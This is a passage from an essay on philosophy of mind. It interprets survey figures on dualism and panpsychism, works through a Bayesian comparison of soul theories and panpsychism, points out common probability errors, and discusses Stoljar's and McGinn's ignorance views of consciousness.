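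The 22 per cent who chose dualism do not all believe in souls. The survey didn't separate property dualists from substance dualists, so it gives no figure for belief in souls. The closest answer it offered was the further-fact view, on which being the same person involves something beyond the continuity of a body or a mind. A soul theorist would probably choose that answer, but so might someone who accepts a further fact without believing in souls.

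Seventy-seven people chose panpsychism, but only 22 said that some particles are conscious. Cosmopsychists could consistently choose panpsychism and deny that particles are conscious, and some respondents may only have been leaning towards the view. Still, the standard view that particles are conscious has very few supporters, even among philosophers who chose panpsychism.

Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) points out that panpsychism wasn't an option in the 2009 survey, and takes its appearance in 2020 as a sign that philosophers now take it seriously. It is such a sign, but the 7.5 per cent who chose it are still a small minority. Individual philosophers seldom change their minds. When Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers that the same people gave in 2009 and 2020, most shifts were under two percentage points. Michael Tye, a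 well-known materialist who adopted a form of panprotopsychism in 2021, is an exception.

The percentage of philosophers who favour a view can't be read as the probability that it is true. If every philosopher were 60 per cent confident in physicalism, all of them could say they leaned towards it, and the survey result would be 100 per cent. Philosophers also read the same articles and learn from the same teachers, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements would be. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that their results are a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on it. The survey still makes extreme confidence hard to justify, because someone who gives physicalism a probability of 99 per cent, or 1 per cent, has to explain what so many informed people have missed.

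### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts by giving panpsychism a probability of 0.2, souls 0.2, and all other views together 0.6. She then considers two pieces of evidence. First, the physical world appears to be causally closed. She would expect this on panpsychism and most of the other views, but less on soul theories, because on many of those theories, souls move bodies. Second, a person seems to be a single, unified subject. She would expect this if people have souls, but less if their minds consist of many smaller ones.

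To find the result, she multiplies across each row and divides by the total of the products, 0.432.

| View | Starting probability | Likelihood of apparent closure | Likelihood of a unified subject | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.125 |
| Souls | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.125 |
| All other views | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.324 | 0.75 |

Panpsychism and souls are now equally probable, and both are less probable than before. Now suppose that, without any new physiological evidence, she decides that apparent closure is less surprising for soul theorists than she thought, and raises that likelihood from 0.3 to 0.6. The product for souls doubles to 0.108 and the total becomes 0.486. The probability of souls is then 0.222, twice panpsychism's 0.111, and the other views have a combined probability of 0.667.

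Whether 0.3 or 0.6 is more reasonable depends on what kind of soul she had in mind. Say that apparent closure has a likelihood of 0.1 if souls affect neurons in ways physiologists would probably have noticed, and 0.9 if their effects are undetectable or don't exist. The weighted average is 0.3 if three-quarters of her initial confidence in souls was in the first kind, and 0.6 if three-eighths was. So the change in ranking comes from an earlier and rather arbitrary decision about how to divide up "souls".

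The example also leaves out the hard problem, which is the main reason anyone considers panpsychism or souls. Suppose she thinks burns were only a third as likely to hurt if one of the other views is true as they were if panpsychism is true or souls exist. With the original likelihoods, panpsychism and souls rise to 0.25 each and the other views fall to 0.5. If she also uses the higher figure for souls and closure, souls get 0.4, panpsychism 0.2 and the others 0.4. A physicalist will reject the factor of a third, because he thinks pain is a brain process and so was bound to occur. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it shows how much the probabilities depend on it.

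### How the numbers can mislead

The panpsychist row describes constitutive panpsychism, which fits closure well but has trouble with unified subjects. Emergentist panpsychism has roughly the opposite strengths, so its likelihoods might be 0.3 for closure and 0.9 for unity. Either version gives a product of 0.054. If a careless defender combined the 0.9 for closure from one version with the 0.9 for unity from the other, panpsychism's probability would rise from 0.125 to 0.3, even though no single version supports that figure. Soul theorists make the same mistake if they appeal to Descartes's independent soul when discussing survival after death and to Hasker's brain-dependent soul when discussing anaesthesia.

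It is also unfair to compare a broad family of views with one detailed theory. Comparing "people have souls of some kind" with Goff's hybrid cosmopsychism, for example, would favour souls before anyone looked at the evidence. Evidence can also make a family of views more likely while making one of its members less likely. As Bradley notes, learning that Bob has a furry pet makes it more likely that he has a dog but less likely that he has a Peruvian hairless dog.

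Counting one consideration twice is harder to notice. Suppose someone in the original example counts "physiologists have found no neurons firing without a physical cause" and "nobody has detected a soul acting on the brain" as separate evidence. Multiplying by the closure figures twice reduces the probability of souls from 0.125 to about 0.045, though the second statement adds almost nothing to the first. Anyone who takes a starting probability from the survey of philosophers and then adjusts it for the zombie argument makes a similar mistake, because the philosophers had already considered zombies when they answered. Someone can also count the unity of the person twice, by finding souls natural because of it and then citing it as evidence for them.

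The row for all other views has to include theories nobody has thought of, and we can't work out how strongly an unknown theory would lead us to expect any given observation. The 0.9 and 0.6 in that row are therefore partly guesses. They don't affect the comparison between panpsychism and souls, because the ratio between those two views depends only on their own rows. So it is easier to defend a claim that one named theory is twice as probable as another than a claim that either has a probability of 0.25.

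### What if we lack the key idea?

Some philosophers think the true theory is among those nobody has thought of. Daniel Stoljar, in his book *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), argues that we are missing some fact about the non-experiential world that is crucial to explaining experience. He imagines intelligent slugs living on a mosaic whose tiles are triangles and pieces shaped like slices of pie. Every circle in the mosaic consists of slices, but the slugs can detect only triangles and complete circles. They know that triangles don't add up to a circle, so a slug philosopher might wrongly conclude that circles are a basic feature of the world.

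If we are like the slugs, the zombie argument fails, because we can't properly conceive of a complete physical copy of a person while we are ignorant of something that makes up both the person and the copy. Stoljar's view is therefore friendly to physicalism in a broad sense. There is a precedent in chemistry, where C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that nobody could deduce the properties of a compound from those of its elements, however much they knew about the elements. Within a few years, physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds.

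Colin McGinn is more pessimistic. He argued in 1989 that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds can't grasp it, just as a rat can't grasp arithmetic. Introspection reveals experiences but not the brain, and the senses reveal the brain only as an object in space. McGinn thought that no amount of introspection or observation would lead us to the property that connects experiences to the brain. In his view, the connection isn't miraculous, and a differently built mind might find it obvious.

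The ignorance view explains why able people have worked on the problem for so long and still disagree. Stoljar's version seems more reasonable than McGinn's, because it is hard to know what future scientists will be unable to think of. Broad's confidence about chemistry supports Stoljar and counts equally against McGinn. But rival theories can appeal to ignorance too. A soul theorist could say that some unknown fact explains how souls move bodies, and a panpsychist could say the same about how small minds combine. Stoljar has to explain why physicalists are more entitled to this appeal than their rivals are.

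A materialist can reply that we already know matter exists and have often been ignorant about it, while it is in question whether souls or conscious particles exist. That is a reason to give more probability to an unknown theory on which experience depends on matter, but not to accept such a theory now. A panpsychist may respond that we already know of one thing physicists' descriptions leave out, namely experience, so we needn't look for something unknown. But if the experiences of particles can't explain human experience, she needs something unknown too.

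### Suspending judgement or holding rough probabilities

A reader might decide to have no opinion, because an exact probability for either view would suggest knowledge that nobody has. In the worked example, defensible changes to two numbers moved the probability of souls between 0.125 and 0.4, and that of panpsychism between 0.111 and 0.25. People who write down a number also tend to forget how they got it.

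If suspending judgement completely means treating all the views alike, it ranks Hasker's theory no higher than the seventeen-minute soul. Suspending judgement is also hard when a choice depends on the answer. The survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy from new matter. About 35 per cent of philosophers thought the person would survive and 40 per cent thought the person would die. Someone deciding whether to step into such a machine would have to act on some view about what a person is, even if she refused to state one.

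Rough probabilities are a reasonable compromise if they are given as wide ranges, along with the assumptions behind them. Someone might put the probability that souls exist between 0.05 and 0.3. She might explain that the range is wide mostly because she is unsure whether souls would leave traces in the brain, and that an unexplained pattern of firing in neurons involved in decisions would raise her estimate towards 0.3. Another person can then disagree with a particular assumption, and both can say in advance what would change their minds.
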